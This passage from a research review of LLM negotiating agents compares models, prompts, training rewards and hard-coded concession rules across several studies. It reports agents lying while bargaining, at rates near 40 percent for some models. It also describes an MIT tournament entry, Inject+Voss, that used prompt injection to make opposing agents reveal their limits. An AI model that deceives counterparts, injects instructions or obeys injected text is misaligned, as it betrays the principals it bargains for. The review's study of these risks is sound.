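The patience setting had a larger effect than the choice of model. When flagship models were paired, buyers kept 80.6 percent of the surplus if they were patient and the seller was not, and 46.1 percent if the seller was patient and they were not. A principal can write any patience value into the prompt, regardless of their actual patience. When the principal was patient (0.9), all nine models did best as sellers if the prompt gave the true value, but five did better as buyers if it understated the principal's patience. GPT-4o-mini gained an average of 278 this way and GPT-5-mini 234, in a game where the surplus is about $960 or $2,160 depending on demand.

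Those gains are probably overstated. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gain could not be negative. Each agent also knew the other's setting, which a real counterpart would not know.

Free text mattered less. When the agents could exchange only numbers, their deal rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent, and the share of the surplus they captured fell from 95.4 to 92.8 percent. Removing free text raised buyers' share from 41.9 to 51.3 percent when both agents were GPT-5-mini, and it also helped buyers with GPT-4o-mini. It helped sellers with Google's two stronger models and made no detectable difference with the other five models. The differences between the companies' models persisted without free text, so they can't come from persuasive writing alone.

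In Liang and Xu's calculation, patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. But the factors they included, which did not cover the model's maker, explained only about 15 percent of the variation between deals. Model tier accounts for two-thirds of the explained variation in surplus captured, but only about 5 percent of the total variation. Better models raise the average result, but one negotiation can still end quite differently from the next.

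### Against business students

Liang and Xu measured the agents against theory. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people. They are a different team from the one that ran the consumer experiment. They used cases from an MBA negotiation course and recorded 167 sessions with students at an elite American business school.

In one negotiation case, students sold a property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 kept 60.3 percent of the surplus. But the students were always the sellers, so GPT-5's share could reflect its skill, an advantage that the case gives the buyer, or both.

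In another case, a job offer with seven terms to settle, students who had just received coaching on this type of negotiation played each side in turn against GPT-5. They kept 53.8 percent of the surplus over 40 deals, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance. GPT-5 is therefore about as good as a newly trained student at such a case, at least when the talks end in a deal, because both results leave out the sessions that ended without one.

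In the job case, GPT-5 had extra help that the *PieArena* team calls scaffolding. Before each message, the model first writes down what each side seems to want, then sets a goal and tactics for the round. To measure the effect, the team had each model negotiate a similar job offer with a copy of itself and recorded how much of the possible joint gain the pair achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87.4 percent.

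| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without scaffolding, the last three models did significantly worse than students, but with it none did. Scaffolding added almost nothing for GPT-5, here or in the property case. These results support the view that better models need less help, but they also mean a company can get much of the benefit of a stronger model by adding steps to a weaker one.

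In cases with several terms, however, the extra steps reduced the calculation accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 80.0 to 56.8 percent and that of Grok-3-mini from 80.6 to 62.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the added text overloads these models, though they did not test this.

### Differences that deal scores hide

*PieArena* also reports how often the agents lied while negotiating. The rate was 39.9 percent for Gemini-3-Pro, 33.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and only 11.3 percent for Grok-4, although all three are strong models. Lying was more common when only the price was at stake. For example, the rate for o4-mini at high reasoning effort rose from 6.4 percent in cases with several terms to 46.8 percent in a case about price alone. Agents that lied more than their counterparts also won slightly more of the surplus, so a company that chose the agent with the largest gains would, if anything,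 get a less honest one.

Newer models calculated far more accurately. Accuracy rose from 5.4 percent with GPT-4.1 to 100 percent with GPT-5.2, and from 15.3 percent with Grok-3 to 93.5 percent with Grok-4. Yet GPT-4.1 almost never accepted a deal worse than walking away, with a compliance rate of 97.8 percent. Poor arithmetic therefore doesn't always lead to bad deals, perhaps because an agent can often tell that an offer is good enough even when it can't work out the exact value.

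Most models complied in nearly every negotiation, but the researchers had selected them partly for this. They started with 326 candidates and dropped any that failed to walk away reliably when no bargaining range existed. The compliance rates of the 13 models they used are therefore little evidence of how a model would behave if a company picked it without such a test.

Following the required format was another separate skill. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record of the deal in only 68.3 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.9 percent, often because they added an explanation to an otherwise correct record. A person would ignore the explanation, but purchasing software might reject the record and lose the deal.

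### Training a model on its own profits

General-purpose models have had no practice at bargaining for money, so part of the case for better models is that training could supply it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can compute after each negotiation. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with this one:

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

Here *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* is the final price and *C* is the seller's cost. In the earlier example, where the budget is $1,000 and the cost is $800, a deal at $900 earns a reward of 0.5 and a deal at $990 earns 0.05. Walking away earns zero. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal earns a negative reward, so walking away is the best choice. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation at once with a reward of −1.

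To compute this, a program needs an exact record of what the agents agreed. The set-up therefore keeps formal offers and acceptances separate from the conversation, as Bergemann's simulator does, and the program takes the price only from those offers and acceptances. The program also needs the seller's cost, which is available in a simulation but which a real buyer would never see.

Even this training relied on a commitment check. Software blocked the simulated seller from accepting anything below cost, because otherwise the buyer might have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes.

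At first the buyer, a version of Qwen3-30B, opened with offers close to its full budget. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while so many sellers refused that its progress stalled. It then raised its opening offers a little, and eventually learned to keep sellers talking while it held out. Given a $56 budget for a $70 beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and offered its full budget in its second message, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

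Over 512 test negotiations, training cut the share in which the buyer offered more than its budget from 10.35 to 0.10 percent. Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had never met in training, and against sellers with instructions to beg, insult or refuse to budge. These are the average rewards:

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | GPT-5.4 as seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
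|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Same model, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

A fairly small trained model thus beat a much stronger general-purpose one against every kind of seller. The average reward of 0.41 against GPT-5.4 is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues give the same number for the buyer's average share in completed deals, and a quarter of these negotiations ended without a deal and so earned nothing. If the share is right, the average reward should be about 0.31, which would still put the trained model well ahead.

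The trained buyer closed 75.0 percent of its negotiations, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4 percent as a buyer against the same seller. The trained buyer won more for its principal, but more of the total surplus was lost. The hostile sellers also followed a fixed style. No one tested the buyer against a seller that had studied its habits and knew, for instance, that an opening offer of $10 could end at $30.

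Bergemann and colleagues had much less success with two smaller versions of Qwen3, which they trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Their reward gave points for well-formed function calls, consistent offers and the share of the surplus, but a loss-making deal scored zero for surplus, the same as walking away.

In tests against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes sold at a loss when no bargaining range existed. It did so in 4.0 percent of cases before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, never exceeded 0.25 percent. As a buyer in the same tests, the smaller model increased its share of the surplus from 11.2 to 36.1 percent with imitation, but fell back to 11.6 percent with reinforcement learning.

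The explicit penalty for exceeding the budget is the most likely reason the first project succeeded where the second failed, and Bergemann and colleagues propose adding a similar one. But the projects also used models of different sizes and different opponents, and only Bergemann's team trained sellers. Training can produce a much better negotiator, but a company that buys one still needs to know what its training rewarded.

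### A weak model that kept to its budget

More capable models do not always keep to their limits better. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini went over budget as a buyer in 0.36 percent of negotiations, while o3, a much stronger reasoning model from the same company, did so in 2.73 percent.

GPT-4o-mini closes fewer deals, which probably explains some of the difference in overspending but not all of it. Even if o3 had closed every negotiation, GPT-4o-mini would have had to close no more than 13 percent of its own for the two to overspend equally often per deal (0.36 / 2.73 = 0.13). It closed about 37 percent as a seller. If it closed as many as a buyer, about 1 percent of its purchases were over budget, still well below o3's rate.

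The type of limit may matter more. The same GPT-4o-mini had the worst record in Liang and Xu's audit, where, as a buyer, it accepted a loss-making contract in 33.9 percent of cases. In the audit it had to calculate the limit for each contract, whereas in the consumer experiment it was given a fixed budget. Stronger models are much better at calculating a limit, but may be little or no better at obeying a fixed one.

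The set-up also affects how often a strong model fails. Bergemann and colleagues had o3 buy from five models in cases with no bargaining range, and it overpaid in only 0.10 percent of them. Their more detailed prompt or their use of function calls for offers could explain o3's better record.

### What an upgrade changes

Suppose a company switches its sales agent from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-Max. In Liang and Xu's audit, when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the share of loss-making deals fell from 20 percent with the older model to none with the newer one. But the seller's share of the surplus fell from 47 to 9 percent. Buyers would get most of the surplus, even though every contract would make a profit and the company's logs would record no violations. The change might be smaller in practice, because the audit replaced the models on both sides. Against the other companies' flagship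 models, Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent as a seller, still the lowest share of the three flagships.

An upgrade on the other side can also cause losses. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 23 times in the 1,000 negotiations where no bargaining range existed, and Gemini-2.5-Flash made 19 such sales. All of these sales were to o3. A company that had tested either model only against the other four buyers would have concluded that it never sells at a loss.

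Liang and Xu advise companies to simulate the exact pairing of models before they delegate a negotiation, and to measure again whenever a provider updates its models. A company can measure again when it changes its own model, but it will rarely know which model a supplier uses or when the supplier replaces it.

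## The case for better instructions

A company can't choose the model its supplier uses, but it can rewrite its own agent's prompt in an afternoon. People who favour this remedy believe that a generic model has already learned how to bargain, because its training text is full of advice on haggling and walking away. On this view, agents bargain badly because their prompts don't tell them to apply that advice, and a company should try a better prompt before it pays for a better model.

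Two results already point this way. The extra planning steps in *PieArena* raised GPT-4.1 from below the level of MBA students to slightly above it, and Liang and Xu's patience setting, a single number in the prompt, changed the division of the surplus more than the choice of model did. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played bargaining games under the same conditions. The people and the models achieved about the same total surplus within their groups, so the models did not lack basic skill. Programs customised for the task extracted more than either, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

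### One model, hundreds of prompts

To measure what a prompt contributes, researchers have to hold the model fixed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) did this in a tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carried out all of them. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2026.

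The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries. About 31 percent had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and almost a fifth had no background in computer science. They could practise on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table, a case the entrants had not seen. After feedback, 197 people submitted a prompt for the final, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Each prompt had to work for either side, so entrants could specify how to negotiate but not the numbers for a particular deal.

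Vaccaro and colleagues count 180,098 negotiations. That is the total if every agent negotiates with every other agent twice per case, once in each role, with one case in the preliminary round and three in the final (254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196).

They scored the agents in four ways. In the chair case, the value an agent claimed was the difference between the agreed price and the price it could get elsewhere, for instance from a used furniture store. In the cases with several terms, it was a number of points, up to 3,500. The value created was the sum of both sides' points. For subjective value, the counterpart rated the fairness of the talks, the relationship and its satisfaction with the result in a questionnaire. Efficiency was the number of messages needed to reach a deal. An agent that failed to agree claimed nothing in the chair case and 500 points in the others.

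The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to a low value of 0.2. In pilot tests, the agents followed their prompts more closely at this setting, so results are easier to attribute to the prompt. A company that runs its agents at a higher temperature can expect more variation.

### What friendliness earned

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents with warm prompts, which told them to be friendly and sympathetic to the other side's needs, tended to do better on every measure, though many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. Dominant agents, which pressed their own interests hard, were especially good at claiming value. In the transcripts, thanks, positive language and questions were associated with deals and with higher value. Long conversations were associated with impasses and were more common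 among dominant agents.

MIT Sloan gives two examples. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Its counterparts walked away so often that it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also to use everything it learned by listening to get as much as it could out of the deal. It reached agreements, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

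Warmth correlated with success across prompts that people chose to write, and somebody who thought of being kind to a machine may have written a better prompt in other ways too. Every counterpart was also GPT-4o-mini, and a different model may respond less to warmth. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude. Each negotiation stood alone, so the tournament can't show whether a reputation for warmth helps with a supplier who comes back every quarter.

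### Two techniques specific to AI

The overall winner, NegoMate, had a prompt that made the model prepare in writing before it negotiated. The model had to work out its role and goals, rank the issues, set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, guess what the other side wanted, and compare several strategies before choosing one. The prompt also told the model to hide these notes from its counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the cases with several terms. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating of all the agents, although it won very good terms from them.

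Negotiation textbooks have recommended this kind of preparation for decades. People rarely do all of it, but an agent can do it every time. The gain may be smaller on current models, because GPT-4o-mini does not reason at length unless told to, while newer models often do. The extra steps in *PieArena* added almost nothing for GPT-5.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means sending text that the other agent's model treats as an instruction rather than as a message from its counterpart. This led opposing agents to disclose their bargaining positions, including their limits. When one of them later proposed worse terms than it had disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss, and waited for a better offer. It was among the best agents at claiming value. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 12 percent,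 which lowered its overall ranking but might not matter to a company that buys from a supplier only once.

Prompt injection is evidence that instructions strongly affect agents, but also that they should not be relied on. The agents that gave away their positions had instructions too, written by people who wanted them to do well. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test injection systematically, so the tournament does not show how often it succeeds.

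### A scoring formula in the prompt

Most entrants told their agents how to behave. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents that are told what counts as a good result and left to work out the behaviour themselves. In its benchmark, AgoraBench, agents bargain over nine kinds of product, from cameras to wine, in nine market settings. The simplest is an ordinary sale of one item. The other eight allow the agents to deceive each other, and some add a monopoly seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Each of these situations has one version with a single product and another with four similar products, so that the buyer can switch to a cheaper one.

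The researchers score the buyer with a measure they call MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × *CS* + 0.88 × *NP* + 1.10 × *AR*

*CS*, the consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the surplus, which Liu and colleagues used as their training reward. *NP*, the negotiation power, measures how far the buyer moved the seller from the first asking price: (asking price − price) / (asking price − seller's cost). *AR*, the acquisition ratio, measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. The maximum score is about 3, and failed talks score zero.

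The weights come from a survey in which 180 online workers compared pairs of negotiations and picked the one that had gone better for the buyer. MERIT predicted their choices with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People evidently care about getting what they wanted as well as about the price.

Oh and colleagues call their prompting method in-context learning. The term usually means putting worked examples in a prompt, but their prompt contains the formula itself, with advice to estimate the seller's cost, keep the calculations private and avoid a failed deal. This prompt changed what the models wrote in their private reasoning. Gemini-1.5-Pro planned to feign disinterest when a basic prompt only asked it to think before acting. With the formula, it guessed from the seller's concessions that a camera had cost about $400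 and worked out what a deal at $450 would be worth.

| Buyers | Products | MERIT, basic prompt | MERIT, with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | One | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| Five older models | Four | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| Six newer models | One | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Six newer models | Four | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| Two newer models, reasoning on | One | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| Two newer models, reasoning on | Four | 1.84 | 2.04 |

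The formula helped every group, including the models that already reasoned before answering. The older models bargained with a different seller from the newer ones, so scores should only be compared along a row. Because a failed negotiation scores zero, dividing the average score by the deal rate gives the score per completed deal. With four products, the older models' score per deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.58, so most of their improvement came from closing deals more often. The newer models' score per deal rose from 1.68 to 1.86.

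An agent that knows the scoring formula should score higher, which would make the gain less impressive. But another model, judging without the formula, also preferred the negotiations of a GPT-4o buyer that had it to those of a buyer with the basic prompt. In most settings, it did so in 70 to 83 percent of comparisons.

Examples did help when the researchers fine-tuned a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that the survey's participants had preferred. The fine-tuned model scored 1.46 with four products and 1.33 with one. With the formula in its prompt instead, the same model scored 1.41 in both cases. Writing the formula into the prompt was therefore about as good as training, and far cheaper.

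The formula has a serious drawback, though, because it rewards buying over budget more than not buying at all. Take the earlier machine, with a budget of $1,000 and a cost of $800, and suppose the seller first asks for $1,100. Buying it for $900 scores 2.20, and buying it for $990 scores 1.48. By the formula as the prompt states it, buying it for $1,050 scores about 1.00, while not buying it scores 0. Only a sentence elsewhere in the prompt forbids an agent from overspending to raise its score when it can't buy within budget.

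### Sellers who knew what buyers wanted

A good prompt can also give the agent information, such as which terms matter most to the counterpart. The agent should then be able to concede terms that matter little to its own side and ask for something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, and the results are a problem for anyone who relies on prompting.

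The researchers, who work at the software company Salesforce, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. For each trial, they randomly weighted how much each side cared about each term. They used a weighted sum to score a contract's value to each side, from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract). Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with instructions to use the critical items as leverage and never concede them without getting something in return.

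With the open model Qwen3-235B on both sides and 100 trials per row, the agents achieved these averages:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's value | Seller's value | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Buyers gained hardly anything from knowing the seller's priorities. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen3, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, so the information again failed to help the seller.

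The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its counterpart from the agent's private reasoning. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with accuracy above 0.7. One listed the seller's top three before either side had made an offer.

When sellers acted on this knowledge, they moved their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining on the terms they cared about most. Where the two sides wanted different options, such as a sedan or a truck, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a higher price in exchange. The final price differed on average by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way.

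In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. This is a correlation, but Oh and colleagues found anchoring in an experiment that changed the opening price. As the buyer of a camera, Gemini-1.5-Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the model named the first price. The weaker Gemini-1.5-Flash paid more when it opened first, $486 instead of $476.

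### A required plan for every offer

Cosentino and colleagues tried an obvious response, a stricter prompt. It required both agents to fill in a template before each offer, stating what they would concede, what they wanted in return and how the two fitted together. The individual offers became more sensible, but the agreements did not improve.

The researchers measured the distance between each deal and the nearest contract that neither side could improve for itself without hurting the other. Giving both agents the list of priorities reduced this distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so information in a prompt can improve the joint outcome. With the template added, the distance was 0.058, a difference well within the margin of error. Talks failed in 20 percent of trials, up from 13 percent, but with 100 trials each this could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain from the template either.

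One exchange shows how reasonable plans can conflict. A buyer offered a down payment of 15 percent if the seller would allow $7,000 for the old car. The seller then planned to throw in the accessories and bring the allowance back down to $5,000. Each offer made sense on its own, but the seller had ignored the buyer's proposed trade and started another.

A supporter of better prompts could argue that these prompts were poor because they told both sides that making a deal was important and urged them to converge late in the talks, which may have softened the sellers. But the buyers received the same advice, and the Qwen3 buyers tended to resist what the seller wanted. The seller's role may also matter, since text about selling cars is full of sellers who try to please, though nobody has tested this. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may connect their concessions better.

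### Why "never exceed $1,000" is only a request

Instructions work well for setting an agent's usual behaviour. They can make it friendlier, slow its concessions, have it name the first price and tell it what information to withhold. If it doesn't thank the seller in one negotiation out of fifty, that does little harm. A spending limit is different because breaking it once can cost more than the agent saved on the other forty-nine deals.

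Consider a prompt for the buyer of the used machine:

> You are buying a used machine for our workshop. Be friendly and ask what matters to the seller. Open at $820 and raise your offer in small steps. Do not reveal your budget. Never exceed $1,000. We need the machine by Friday, so do your best to close.

Suppose after eight messages the seller claims to have another buyer at $1,050, and offers the machine at that price if the agent accepts now. The sentence about $1,000 makes the agent less likely to accept, but the sentence about Friday and the seller's pressure both make it more likely to. No separate step compares $1,050 with $1,000 and blocks the acceptance.

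Capital letters, repetition or a threat may further reduce the chance that the agent accepts, but no wording guarantees that it never will. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't guarantee this either. The model would always choose the most likely continuation, but each negotiation produces a different text, and in some of them the most likely continuation may be to accept.

Real prompts contain the same conflict. In one AgoraBench setting, the buyer has $550 and must quit if the price is too high, but its prompt also includes a reminder that it is eager to buy a particular camera listed at $750.

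Even a small chance that an agent will break its limit matters if a company negotiates often. If an agent breaks its limit with probability *q* in each negotiation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in *n* negotiations is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 0.36 percent, the lowest rate that Zhu and colleagues found for buyers, a company has a 51 percent chance of at least one violation in 200 negotiations. Such events barely change average scores. In the chair case of the MIT final, each agent had 392 negotiations, and an agent that overpaid by $50 once would have lowered its average by only 13 cents.

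"Do not reveal your budget" is also a request that the agent may not follow. A company can instead leave its real limit out of the prompt. If the prompt gives a budget of $950, the agent cannot disclose the real limit of $1,000, but the company may miss deals between the two figures.

To enforce the request, a company needs a commitment check that refuses to send any acceptance above $1,000. Neither the seller's arguments nor a prompt injection can change the check's outcome, as long as the software takes the limit from the company's records and not from the conversation. Cosentino and colleagues used a similar rule in their experiment, counting a deal only if it left both sides better off than walking away. The rule prevented agents from concluding loss-making deals, whatever their reasoning, but it did not make the sellers any better at bargaining.

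## The case for taking the price out of the model's hands

A commitment check can stop an agent from paying $1,050, but the model still chooses every offer below the limit and can choose badly. In one transcript from Oh and colleagues, a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 and closed the deal.

Some designers therefore let ordinary software set every price and decide whether to accept each offer. The language model only reads the counterpart's messages and puts the software's decisions into words. The main advantage is that a program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same numbers. As with a commitment check, the seller's arguments can't change the result. If an auditor asks why the agent offered $775 in the fifth round, the company can point to a formula. The model's task is also easier, so a small, cheap model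 may be good enough.

### Separating the price from the wording

The idea is older than today's language models. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits a negotiator into three parts. A parser uses keyword rules to reduce each incoming message to a label. If a buyer says $275 is a bit much for an old television and asks about $150, the label is *propose(150)*. A manager then chooses the label for the reply, and a generator finds a suitable sentence from past negotiations between people, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the number.

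Earlier systems learned strategy and wording together, and reinforcement learning tended to ruin their language. When He and colleagues trained such systems on Craigslist sales, three sentences made up more than 80 percent of what each system wrote.

In one of their designs, a learned manager chose the type of move and a hand-written rule set the price. The rule split the difference between the two sides' current proposals and rejected any offer worse than the agent's bottom line. Online workers bargained with it over real Craigslist listings. On a scale where 1 is the agent's target price and 0 is the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target, this agent averaged 0.23. An agent that learned to produce words directly averaged −0.32. Both agents reached a deal in 75 percent of their negotiations.

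Separation doesn't guarantee a good strategy, though. Another manager, trained to maximise its own gain, averaged 1.00 but reached agreement in only 22 percent of talks. It had practised against a simulated partner that gave in after a few refusals, so it learned to repeat one price. Real people got annoyed and left.

Xia, He and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to large language models in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*. They had noticed that models playing the buyer opened far too high, with GPT-4's first bid averaging 90 percent of its budget. Their remedy, OG-Narrator, uses a separate offer generator, whose offers start at half the budget and rise in equal steps to the full budget at the deadline. The buyer accepts if the seller's price is no higher than the generator's next offer. The model acts as narrator, receiving each decision and writing the message that goes with it.

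Xia and colleagues tested it on 930 products from Amazon's price history, with GPT-3.5 as the seller. They set the list price at the product's highest past price, the seller's cost at the lowest, and the buyer's budget at 80 percent of the list price. The profits below are averages per valid session, on a scale where 1 means the buyer took the whole surplus. Liu and colleagues later used the same scale as a training reward. The deal rates cover only sessions with a bargaining range.

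| Buyer | Profit, model alone | Profit, OG-Narrator | Deals, model alone | Deals, OG-Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | −0.13 | 1.24 | 31.8% | 76.0% |
| Yi-34B | −0.17 | 1.84 | 33.7% | 89.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.55 | 1.77 | 47.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-7B | −1.16 | 1.08 | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| Phi-2 | −0.03 | 2.27 | 13.6% | 88.1% |

Phi-2 is a small model built for basic programming, with no training in conversation. It completed 47 valid sessions on its own and 890 with the generator, so a model evidently doesn't need to know how to bargain to put an offer into words.

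However, these profits are too high to be a reliable forecast, because an average above 1 means that sellers often sold below cost. For a typical product with a list price of $100, the buyer's budget was $80 and the seller's cost was about $51, so the generator's opening offer of $40 was already a loss for the seller. GPT-3.5 often accepted such offers. Even where no bargaining range existed, buyers with OG-Narrator closed between 66 and 88 percent of sessions, always at a loss to the seller. A better seller would refuse these deals. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a seller and cut its rate of below-cost sales from 14.8 percent to zero.

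OG-Narrator also lowered the opening bid when it took the choice of price away from the model, so a prompt telling the model to open at half its budget might have achieved part of the gain. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model could one day set the steps between offers more flexibly than their linear formula does.

### How a concession rule works

OG-Narrator's straight line is one case of a more general formula. *Negotiation decision functions*, as Faratin, Sierra and Jennings called such rules in 1998, turn the deadline and the counterpart's behaviour into the next offer, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts. The version that depends only on time is:

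offer(*t*) = opening + (ceiling − opening) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*)

Here *t* is the current round, *T* is the last round, and *β* controls how early the buyer concedes. The buyer of the used machine opens at $700, has a ceiling of $1,000 and has ten rounds. In round 5, half the time has gone, so *t*/*T* is 0.5.

With *β* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the buyer has conceded 0.5² = 0.25 of the $300 between opening and ceiling and offers $775. With *β* = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the buyer has conceded about 0.707 of the distance and offers about $912. With *β* = 1, the offers rise in a straight line.

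| Round | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $703 | $730 | $795 |
| 2 | $712 | $760 | $834 |
| 5 | $775 | $850 | $912 |
| 6 | $808 | $880 | $932 |
| 9 | $943 | $970 | $985 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The software accepts a seller's price if it is no higher than the software's own next offer. If a seller asks for $900 in round 5, the buyer with *β* = 2 accepts, while the buyer with *β* = 0.5 counteroffers $775. Neither buyer can pay more than $1,000.

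Suppose the seller takes the first offer of at least $800. The patient buyer then pays $808 in round 6, while the quick one pays $834 in round 2. The patient buyer saves $26 but loses the deal if the seller leaves after round 5. Choosing *β* is therefore a business decision about how much a lost deal matters.

### When the target moves during the talks

Freight brokers face this decision thousands of times a day. A broker finds a truck for a shipper's load and haggles with the trucking company, or carrier, over the rate. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) presents a concession rule designed for brokers. Wang and Bras work at an American logistics company, Transportation Insight / NTG.

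For each load, the broker's pricing software supplies a minimum rate, a maximum rate and a target in between. The broker starts near the minimum and concedes toward the target, while the maximum serves only as a limit for walking away. Nguyen and colleagues set *β* from the spread, which is the gap between target and minimum as a percentage of the minimum:

*β* = 3 / spread

At a spread of 1 percent, *β* is 3 and the broker concedes quickly, because holding out could save little and might lose the truck. At 7.5 percent, *β* is 0.4 and the broker holds firm. The 3 is a setting a company can change.

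A broker's target price can change during a negotiation. In 2026, a disruption in the Strait of Hormuz pushed diesel futures up 14 percent in a day, and brokers had to revise their targets for hundreds of ongoing negotiations.

Suppose the minimum is $2,000 and the target is $2,060. The spread is 3 percent, *β* is 1, and in round 3 of 10 the broker offers $2,018. The target then rises to $2,180. The spread becomes 9 percent and *β* falls to one third, so the rule now leaves most of the increase to the later rounds. In round 4 it gives $2,000 + $180 × 0.4³, or $2,011.52. The broker's offer has dropped by $6.48 even though the market rate has risen. Nguyen and colleagues say carriers take a lowered offer as a sign of bad faith.

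The repair keeps two counters, one for the real round and one for the position on the concession curve. After a change of target, the software finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer (the anchor) and resumes from there. In the example, the broker has already conceded $18 of the new $180, or a tenth, so the matching position is 10 × 0.1^(1/3), about 4.64. The software rounds this up to 5 and continues with positions 6, 7 and so on.

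| Round | Plain rule | Anchor-and-resume |
|---|---|---|
| 3, before the rise | $2,018.00 | $2,018.00 |
| 4 | $2,011.52 | $2,022.50 |
| 5 | $2,022.50 | $2,038.88 |
| 6 | $2,038.88 | $2,061.74 |

Rounding up ensures the new offer is never below the old one, and the software never goes above the new target. If the target drops below the broker's last offer, the broker repeats that offer. Each step depends only on the last offer and the new curve, so the guarantee holds however many times the target moves.

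### What the freight simulations found

Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 simulated negotiations on invented loads. In each one, the target changed at a random point between rounds 2 and 7. Of these, 105,000 tested five broker rules against five scripted types of carrier. One type conceded steadily, one copied the broker's concessions, and one waited until late to concede. Of the other two, one opened high and barely moved, and the other made one large drop and then conceded very slowly.

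Savings are the share of the gap between the maximum and minimum rates that the broker keeps in a completed deal. The last column is savings multiplied by the agreement rate, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Broker's rule | Agreement | Savings | Lowered offers per negotiation | Savings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (*β* = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.074 | 0.477 |
| Straight line (*β* = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.165 | 0.473 |
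| Quick (*β* = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.262 | 0.460 |
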